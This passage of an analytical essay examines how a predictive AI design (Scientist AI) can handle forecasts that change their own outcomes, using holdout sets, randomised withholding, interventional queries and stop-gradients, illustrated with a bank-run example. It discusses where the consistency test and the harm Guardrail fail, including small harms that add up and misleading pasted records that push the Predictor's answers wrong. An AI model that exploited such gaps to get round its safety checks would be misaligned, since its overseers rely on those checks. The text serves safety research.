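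Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same thing in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, and it learned only from predictions that were hidden. When a prediction was released, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company due to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a released prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on released ones, because every company then earned 30% more than predicted. A released prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but nothing in the training led the network to that number.

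How much this matters depends on what people want the prediction for. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, want risk scores to estimate the risk under standard care without a score, because a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know what would happen otherwise. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly notes that someone who asks for a warning about future dangers hopes to use it to prevent them.

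In the bank-rescue example, suppose 80% of the lenders would fail if no forecast were published. A system trained on cases where its forecasts were withheld announces 80%, the government steps in, and 20% fail. The forecast is off by 60 points, but it correctly predicted what would have happened without publication.

The Scaffold's consistency test, however, requires an answer that remains correct after release, and the holdout figure of 20% does not. The holdout also can't show which figure would pass. It shows only the failure rate when no forecast is announced, and the announced group shows only the rate after a forecast of 90%. To learn what follows an announcement of 10%, someone would have to announce 10% to a few lenders, or the network would have to infer the result.

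In the meantime, the Scaffold could at least label the number accurately, as the chance of failure if the system had given no answer, though depositors might not read the label.

### How many cases to withhold

A larger holdout gives the next version better data and leaves more people without an answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the population, n the size of the holdout, and k₁ the average cost for a person who receives no score. k₂(n) is the average cost for a person who receives a score trained on n cases. It falls as n grows, quickly at first and then slowly. They prove that if k₁ does not depend on n, and a good enough score beats no score, then ℓ has a single lowest point, and it lies above the size at which the score merely matches care without one.

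As an invented example, suppose that k₂(n) = c + 1/n and that people without a score suffer an average of 0.04 more bad outcomes than people with a perfect score, so k₁ − c = 0.04. The best holdout size is then √(N / 0.04), which is 500 people in a population of 10,000.

| Holdout size | Extra bad outcomes from going without a score | Extra bad outcomes from an imperfect score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
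| 100 | 4 | 99 | 103 |
| 500 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 3 | 103 |

If nobody had a score, there would be 400 extra bad outcomes. With four times the population, the best holdout doubles in size, so its share falls from 5% to 2.5%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that the best holdout grows with the square root of the population whenever a score's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also advise erring on the large side. In the example, a holdout that is 250 people too small adds about ten bad outcomes, while one that is 250 too large adds about three.

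The paper's worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to women with high scores. Retraining on everyone would make the high-risk women look safe because many of them had taken aspirin. The example is set in a hypothetical region of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year. Engineers refit the score every five years, so N is about 400,000, and doctors are assumed to treat the 10% of women with the highest scores.

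One method estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 cases expected over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of k₂, gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The second holdout is 30% larger, but the expected number of cases differs by only eight, so the exact size hardly matters in that range. Both holdouts are about 3% of the women.

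The paper's two figures for the rate without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%, imply 8,800 to 9,400 cases if nobody received the score. The same figures imply roughly 17 to 32 more cases among the women in the smaller holdout than if they had received it. I would not base policy on these numbers, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had no access to the original patient data and estimated the score's learning curve from synthetic data built to resemble it.

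The paper also proves a more general result for cases where the true risks drift over time and the score is useful in proportion to its accuracy. Keeping an old score, or retraining it on everyone, then leads to a total cost that grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With holdouts, and with more frequent updates as the population grows, the cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). A population eight times as large would then have four times the cost instead of at least eight. The theorem is about very large populations, so it is a weak guide for a country with 1,000 lenders.

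Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues draw the holdout as late as possible before each update, so that the new score reflects recent conditions. They also urge developers to plan for updates before the first release, and SPARRA illustrates why. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* aimed to estimate patients' risk without a score, but doctors could already see the old one. Such planning may be uncommon, as the review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that models in clinical use may lack a strategy for updating.

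### Randomised answers at a search engine

Online advertising provides large-scale evidence that randomisation is practical. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search pages. An advertisement needs a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results, where more people click. The researchers multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 for 95% of pages. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

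They used this one dataset to estimate what would have happened under reserves that nobody had set. They weighted each page by the probability of its random number under the new setting, divided by its probability under the setting in use. The same method works for the banks. If the Scaffold withheld half the forecasts instead of a tenth, each lender whose forecast was withheld would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, and each lender whose forecast was announced would get 0.5 / 0.9. The 20 failures in the withheld group would count as 100 and the 810 in the announced group as 450, which gives a failure rate of 55%.

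Bottou and colleagues checked their estimates against a second batch of pages, which ran at the same time with reserves actually lowered by about 18%. The measured number of advertisements, clicks and revenue closely matched the estimates. They also ran the ordinary system beside the randomised one to measure the effect of the randomness. The randomness put slightly more advertisements in the prominent positions, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

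Some pages received very large weights because they were common under the new setting and rare under the old one, and a few such pages can dominate an estimate. Bottou and colleagues set the most extreme weights to zero and then calculated how large the resulting error could be. If that error could be large, the experiment did not try enough different settings, and collecting more of the same data won't help. More of the same data does help when the ordinary sampling error is large. A bank holdout has the first problem for every forecast between silence and 90%, because it tried none of them.

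The estimates describe a change in the reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", a condition that forecasts would often break. People who see too many irrelevant advertisements learn to ignore them, and advertisers change their bids, but these reactions take weeks to build up. Bottou and colleagues deliberately randomised page by page, so the same person could see pages from different groups and had little chance to adapt to either. A bank holdout, by contrast, is used because depositors react to forecasts.

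To detect slow reactions, an experiment has to keep the same people in the same group for a long time. Bottou and colleagues report that ordinary comparisons between groups of users typically take a couple of months. Splitting advertisers into groups as well is harder because each auction involves several of them, and the researchers think controlling for both users and advertisers at once is probably impossible. I know of no comparable experiment with a public forecasting system.

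### Is it right to withhold a warning?

In the first example of this section, withholding the forecast protects lenders. Of the hundred lenders in the holdout, 20 fail, whereas 90 would have failed after a 90% forecast. In the bank-rescue example, withholding the forecast harms lenders. There, 80 of the lenders in the holdout fail, whereas only 20 would have failed after a warning. Before the first holdout, nobody knows whether withholding forecasts will protect lenders or harm them.

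Equipoise, the medical term for genuine uncertainty about which of two options is better for a patient, is a usual condition for a fair trial. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss it alongside informed consent, truth-telling, and the principles of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people justly. Consent looks difficult here, since a patient who learns that a score exists but will not reach her doctor may reasonably ask for it. For the banks, it is unclear who would consent, because a lender might welcome having an answer withheld when its depositors would resent it.

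Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that holdouts look "ethically tenuous" but argue that refusing them is often worse, because a holdout limits the harm from missing information to a few people, while without one everyone eventually gets a score that has become inaccurate. If leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, they accept that everyone must have a worse score. They see less difficulty with holdouts for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often adequate.

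They also reject training on patients who received a score but no treatment. Those patients went untreated for a reason, usually that somebody thought they were at low risk.

The argument seems right as far as it goes, but retraining, unlike a single trial, needs a new holdout each time. Once the first holdout has shown that the warnings save lives, equipoise is lost, and the second withholds something known to be useful. The designers can then justify only a smaller holdout, perhaps with fewer high-risk cases and weights to correct for that, so the data in later rounds are noisier.

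*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the problem by having the oracle predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. Every real answer still goes to its user, so no one misses a warning. But this produces no unaffected outcomes to observe, so the prediction is only as good as the system's existing model of a world without its answers, which the holdout was supposed to test.

### When the forecast reaches the withheld cases

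Depositors at a lender whose forecast is withheld can still read that 900 similar lenders each have a 90% chance of failing. If that frightens them, the holdout no longer shows what happens without the forecast. Suppose their fear raises the holdout's failure rate from 20% to 60%. The forecast's apparent effect then shrinks from 70 points to 30. A Predictor trained on the holdout now returns 60%, the Scaffold releases that forecast, and 70% of the lenders fail, so the holdout has not prevented the drift.

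Withholding a forecast can also affect the outcome. A missing forecast could start a run on a lender if depositors suspect that officials are hiding the worst figures. Depositors can learn nothing from a missing forecast if they know that a lottery decides which lenders get none.

A second forecaster causes a similar problem. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for something like the stock market. Each group hides some of its own oracle's answers, but the others' answers stay public, so each oracle learns from outcomes the others influenced. If two companies each withhold a random tenth of their forecasts about the 1,000 lenders, only about ten lenders have no forecast from either. If both withhold forecasts for the same random tenth, a hundred lenders have none. Competitors would have to agree to do this, and credit-rating agencies and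 newspapers would have to withhold their forecasts too for those lenders to have no public forecast.

The usual remedy is to withhold answers from whole groups that have little contact with one another. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to patients with scores and others only to patients without, so that doctors don't apply what they learned from the scores to patients without them. They add that lasting changes in doctors' habits matter less, because the next score can account for them as part of the drift it has to follow. For the banks, the groups might be regions. But if failure rates differ between regions by about 10 points for local reasons, a holdout of one region with 100 lenders has a standard error of about 11 points rather than 4. A national panic would also spread to the holdout region.

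### One-off events and slow outcomes

A holdout needs many similar cases, so it doesn't work for a single national election, where the system either publishes its forecast or doesn't. Rare events are hard to measure even when there are many cases. If a disaster strikes one case in a thousand, a holdout of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no disasters. Estimating the disaster rate with a standard error half as large as the rate itself would take about 4,000 withheld cases. Disaster forecasts are also the ones people would least like to withhold.

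The best available approach to such questions is to withhold answers on many ordinary ones and hope that the network learns how people react to its forecasts in general. Local elections, for example, might teach it something about national ones. Choosing at random which answers to withhold doesn't ensure this, because its guarantee covers only the mix of questions that actually arrive, and a rare kind of question would hardly ever come up in training.

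Slow outcomes are a problem for any system that learns by checking its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of asking how to have a healthy climate in a hundred years. If the Scaffold withholds a ten-year forecast in 2030 as a holdout, the forecast has to stay hidden until 2040, and later versions must not answer the same question in the meantime. The training data on ten-year questions would always be at least ten years out of date.

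Engineers could instead grade early signs, such as withdrawals in the two weeks after a forecast, but these would show whether people reacted, not how things ended. The same paper describes a method called debate, in which two systems argue for rival answers and a person rewards the more convincing one without waiting for the outcome. Because that person has read the answers, the grade doesn't provide an outcome unaffected by them.

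### Too little data for a system that answers everything

Bottou and colleagues had 22 million pages to study one setting, whereas a general question-answering system would receive thousands of kinds of questions. Suppose it publishes 100,000 forecasts a year, spread evenly over 5,000 kinds of questions. A 10% holdout would withhold two forecasts of each kind per year. For an event with a 20% rate, an estimate of that rate from two outcomes has a standard error of about 28 percentage points.

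Pooling all 10,000 withheld cases gives a precise average, but that average may still mislead. If half the forecasts raise the probability of what they predict by 20 percentage points and the other half lower it by 20, the average effect is zero, and an auditor could conclude that the answers are harmless. The pooled data help only if the network can learn which kinds of question show similar effects.

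Less data is needed than this suggests, because most answers can't affect their own truth. A question about the boiling point of a compound, or about what happened in 1931, needs no holdout. The designers could limit the lottery to public forecasts about people's behaviour and withhold a larger share of those. They could also keep the released cases in the dataset, labelled with the answer given, instead of discarding nine tenths of the new records as a strict counterfactual oracle would. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues leave combining released and withheld cases to future work. In the bank example, combining them would give the next Predictor both figures, 20% when no forecast is released and 90% after a forecast of 90%. It would still have to be trained to use each figure for the right questions.

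## Training the network to treat its answers as interventions

To keep the 20% and the 90% apart, Bengio and colleagues make the released answer part of the question. Their Requirement 3.28 is that training must teach the Predictor to answer queries of the form

Q(y | x, do(released answer to question a = q)).

This is the probability of y, given x, if the system announces q in reply to question a. This remedy trains the network to predict the effects of its answers, whereas holdouts and exclusion are meant to provide data that no answer has affected.

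### A separate answer for each announcement

In the bank example, a correct model would return a different number for each announcement:

| If the system announces | Predictor's answer | Gap between the two | Odds of failure compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20% | – | the same |
| 10% | 10% | none | 0.44 times |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.44 times |
| 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.7 times |
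| 50% | 50% | none | 4 times |
| 60% | 70% | 10 points | 9.3 times |
| 90% | 90% | none | 36 times |

The Scaffold needs the gaps for its consistency test, and the Guardrail needs the odds. If the network treats its answers as interventions, a year in which 60% of lenders fail after an announcement of 55% is evidence about what happens after that announcement. It is no reason for the network to return 60% when someone asks what would happen with no announcement.

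The question a can also differ from the question y. For example, engineers could ask how likely unemployment in a town is to rise if the system announces a 90% forecast for small lenders. This would cover the effects of one forecast on the data for another.

Setting an answer is different from learning that the system gave it. Suppose half of the lenders are fragile, and the system publishes forecasts for 90% of the fragile ones and 10% of the sound ones. Someone who learns that Castle received a forecast should raise the probability that Castle is fragile from 50% to 90%. If the forecast is instead set by intervention, written do(·), the probability should stay at 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that adding an intervention to a query changes only the Predictor's estimates about the future. Auditors could easily check this by asking about last year's accounts with and without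 the announcement and comparing the answers, but a network that ignored announcements altogether would also pass.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the formal language in which they define queries does not yet include expressions with do(·). The requirement that only the posterior reaches the lowest loss applies to queries in that language, so it does not strictly apply to do(·) queries, which the Scaffold depends on most. They sketch a fix that treats an intervention as conditioning on an extra variable, but leave the details for later.

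### Two places where training must not send a signal

The second half of Requirement 3.28 concerns simulated chains of events. During training, the system might simulate announcing q, depositors reading it and some of the lenders failing, and then measure its error in predicting the failures. Training reduces this error by tracing how each earlier quantity contributed to it. If the trace ran back through q to the network, training could teach the network to announce answers that make failures easier to predict. Under the requirement, the trace must stop at q, the released answer.

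In the slope formula of Oesterheld and colleagues, the cut removes the second term, which rewards a forecast for its influence on the outcome.

The other cut separates beliefs about the past from predictions about the future. Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective with two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past covers the existing records, their causes and the mechanisms that explain them, while Q_future covers what happens after a release. The stop-gradient, sg, is an instruction to the training software to treat a number as fixed, so that training cannot adjust whatever produced it.

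The Predictor in the earlier example is evenly split on whether the small lenders were doomed, so its beliefs imply a 55% failure rate without a forecast. If the network currently answers 90%, its answer is 35 points higher than its beliefs imply. Ordinary training could close this gap by lowering the answer toward 55% or by making the Predictor believe that forecasts don't matter, which no record supports. With the stop-gradient, training can change only the answer.

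Bengio and colleagues present this as one sufficient way to satisfy their informal ban on rewarding a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They have not yet analysed whether it satisfies the formal version, consequence-invariance. It also does not protect against drift when the records themselves support the wrong theory.

### Where the response curve comes from

Neither cut gives the network any information about depositors. Bengio and colleagues mention two sources of such information in Remark 3.29. The first is training examples written in do-notation, which engineers could generate from sampled pieces of causal models. These can teach the network what the notation means and make its answers agree with its theories, but they add no information beyond those theories. The second is a set of small, deliberate experiments, or "toy opportunities for performative prediction", whose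 results go into the dataset.

Records of earlier releases are a third source. In the history that started from 55%, the system announced 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the failure rates were 60%, 70%, 90% and 90%. If engineers logged the announcements, the next Predictor could learn that between 55% and 70% each extra point announced adds two points to the failure rate. Extending that line downward gives a failure rate of 50% after an announcement of 50%, 30% after 40%, and zero after 25% or less. The Scaffold would then find three consistent answers: 90%, 50% and about 0%.

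Under the harm criterion, the system would announce about 0%, and 10% of the lenders would fail. The forecast would be 10 points too low because the system had never announced a low figure, so the log didn't show that the curve flattens at 10%. Even so, 80 fewer lenders per hundred would fail than the year before, and the next version could use the new record to correct the mistake.

This favourable result assumes that the network attributes the rising failures to the forecasts rather than to some change in the lenders over those years. Phrasing the question as an intervention does not remove the need for overlap in the records.

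The network also needs a basis for applying old records to new forecasts. In the formal framework, a forecast from the fourth version and one from the fifth are separate variables. Requirement 3.32 connects them: every future variable must share its mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its causes, with some past variable. Bengio and colleagues justify this by assuming that causal laws don't change over time.

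That assumption is reasonable for physics, but for depositors it depends on how we state the law. The law "depositors withdraw when they read 90%" would stop being true after a few false alarms. "Depositors withdraw when they trust the forecast and expect others to withdraw" might last, but to learn it, the network needs records from periods of high and low trust. The first release has no earlier forecasts by the system to draw on, and the closest precedents are reactions to newspapers and credit-rating agencies.

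### Choosing between consistent answers

When several answers pass the consistency test, the choice among them must follow explicit, audited criteria under Requirement 5.19. Acceptable criteria include the training objective, calibration on the existing dataset, the size of any remaining inconsistency, fixed test suites and the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

Most of these can't distinguish 10% from 90% in the bank example, because both answers are consistent and both come from the same Predictor with the same record on old data. Only the harm estimate favours 10%. An explicit criterion can also be a bad one. "Release the consistent answer with the lowest expected error" is easy to audit, but it selects 90% in the variant where 25% of lenders fail in calm years.

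If no answer is consistent, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest inconsistency, but this rule can be fragile. Suppose the government rescues lenders only when the announced figure is above 50%, and a rescue cuts the share that fail from 80% to 20%. An announcement of 50% misses by 30 points and one of 50.1% misses by 30.1, so the Scaffold announces 50%. The government then does nothing, and sixty more lenders per hundred fail than if the Scaffold had announced 50.1%. The Guardrail would not block the 50% announcement, because it blocks only increases in harm over silence, and 80% of the lenders would fail in silence too. Designers who anticipated this could put harm ahead of consistency, which the requirement allows.

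One objection is that this lets whoever writes the criteria choose between futures. The choice looks easy in the bank example because nearly everyone prefers ten failures to ninety. But suppose undecided voters in an election tend to back the expected winner, so that forecasts of 45% and 55% for a candidate would each come true. The candidates' supporters would disagree about which forecast is harmful, and any criterion that chooses between them favours a candidate. Withholding the forecast would also affect the race, compared with publishing either one.

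Bengio and colleagues leave open the definition of harm, which they regard as a normative decision for people to make. They add that it doesn't need to be perfect, since it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis. That seems too optimistic here, because if the Scaffold also uses the definition to break ties, the definition determines the outcome whenever several answers are consistent.

The best reply is that a written criterion at least makes the choice visible, so people can read it, dispute it and change it. Without a criterion, something else would determine the choice. For the banks it was chance, through two extra failures in the first dataset, and nobody could have objected because nobody saw that a choice was being made. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose surrounding institutions that would help. People would set the unacceptable harms and risk thresholds, independent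 verifiers would check proposed actions, and records of each decision would support later audits.

Auditors can read a rule that favours the lowest predicted harm, but the predictions it relies on still come from the network. The safeguards also consider only one answer at a time. The Guardrail estimates the effect of each release with the policy for every other question held fixed. Suppose that each of 900 lender forecasts raises the log-odds of a national panic by 0.01, well below a threshold of 0.1. If the effects add up, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would have to establish how small increases combine, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases. The consistency test has a similar weakness, because it checks each forecast separately although a run can spread from one lender to the next.

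### Whether small experiments carry over to large effects

Bengio and colleagues mention the toy experiments in one sentence and don't describe a design. One version might tell each of 1,000 volunteers a randomly chosen probability that they will pick red over blue, then record what they pick. Because the probabilities are random, the results would show the response curve across the full range of values, at little cost and no risk to anyone.

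Suppose that every five extra points in the announced figure shift the volunteers' choices by one point, and that the network applies the same slope to banks. It would predict that announcing 90% raises failures from 20% to 34%, when they would actually rise to 90%. The Guardrail would then predict that the odds of failure double, when they would actually increase 36-fold. Depositors run partly because they expect other depositors to run, whereas each volunteer in the colour-picking game reacts alone.

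The mistake would do less damage in the consistency test, as long as the network has learned the correct rate at which lenders fail without a forecast. If that rate is 20%, the mild curve has one consistent answer, also 20%. The Scaffold would announce it, and only 10% of the lenders would fail. But if the network had learned the pooled rate of 83% as the rate without a forecast, the Scaffold would again announce 83% and cause a run. Toy experiments can teach the network how strongly people react to forecasts, but engineers would still need a holdout or suitable old records to find the failure rate without one.

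Some lessons probably carry over more easily, such as the meaning of the do-notation and the fact that people act on the system's answers. Experiments in which people react to one another would also come closer to a bank run, such as one where volunteers hold shares in a common pot that pays out in full only if few of them withdraw early. The stakes would still be small, and Requirement 3.32 would justify the transfer only if the same mechanism governs the game and the bank. Bengio and colleagues do not propose a way to test whether it does.

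### How networks have handled interventional questions

Bengio and colleagues report no experiment with a network trained this way, and in September 2026 Lu and Bengio still described Scientist AI in terms of design requirements. The closest recent evidence is about networks that answer do-queries about things other than their own answers.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented causal worlds with 5 to 12 variables each. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden common cause made X and Y tend to move in opposite directions in ordinary records, although setting X higher would raise Y. The network had to predict Y for several values of X that someone sets from outside. Each question came with a few records from the same world, either ordinary observations or the results of interventions on X. Xun trained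 a separate network for each mix of records:

| Records that came with the question | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Xun estimates that even ideal inference from so few records would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds, so the four errors in the last row are consistent with chance. With confounded records, the networks mostly got the direction wrong, even though all their training questions were about interventions. In a separate comparison, Xun raised the share of such questions in training from none to all, and the predicted effects grew larger but their direction still followed the observations. At the highest share, the network learned early in training how interventions differ from observations, then lost the distinction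 as training continued. Adding more questions about interventions, or more computing power, may therefore not be enough if the accompanying records are misleading.

In the mixed case, the network had the ability it needed, since it got 7 of 9 worlds right when Xun removed the observations from the questions without retraining it. In another test, each question came with four interventional records. Adding one observation did little harm, and the network got 31 of 37 worlds right. With four added, it got only 17 right and reversed 11.

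A user could cause the same error by asking what would happen if the system announced 10% and pasting in a report that ninety of a hundred lenders closed last year. The Predictor might follow the report and return a high figure. The Scaffold could remove such reports from the context, but the network also uses the context to infer which world it is in. Networks that Xun trained with no records predicted almost no effect.

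In all of Xun's original training worlds, raising X raised Y. Xun then tested the networks on small causal graphs from the CLadder benchmark. The true effect was negative in 27 of these worlds. Of the two networks trained with interventional records, one got the direction wrong in 25 of them and the other in 24. If most toy experiments involved self-fulfilling forecasts, a Predictor could likewise learn to treat every forecast as self-fulfilling, and misjudge influenza warnings, which are self-defeating. Engineers should include both kinds, but that may not be enough. When Xun retrained the networks with effects in both directions, the one that saw only interventions improved on worlds like those it was trained on, but the bias toward positive effects remained on the benchmark.

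This is a preprint by a single author, and it uses synthetic worlds. The records were included in the question, whereas a Scientist AI would absorb most of its records in training. None of the records in the study described a system's own released answers. It is also unclear how the results change with network size. At 0.93 billion parameters, the network with mixed records still reversed the effect in 14 of 44 worlds. The network with only interventions reversed it in 3 of 50, but predicted almost no effect in 33.

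Evidence from large language models on social questions is less direct. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 744 published social-science studies. The model reads about a policy and its setting and must propose how to measure the policy's effect, including the statistical method, the variables and the assumptions. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% on choosing the statistical model, though newer models have since replaced it. The test measures how well a model plans a study, a skill that would help engineers estimate a response curve, but not whether it can predict what a policy or a forecast would do.

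Bengio and colleagues suggest taking an existing language model, training it further on contextualized data with their objective, and comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. They don't intend to build their Predictor from an existing model.
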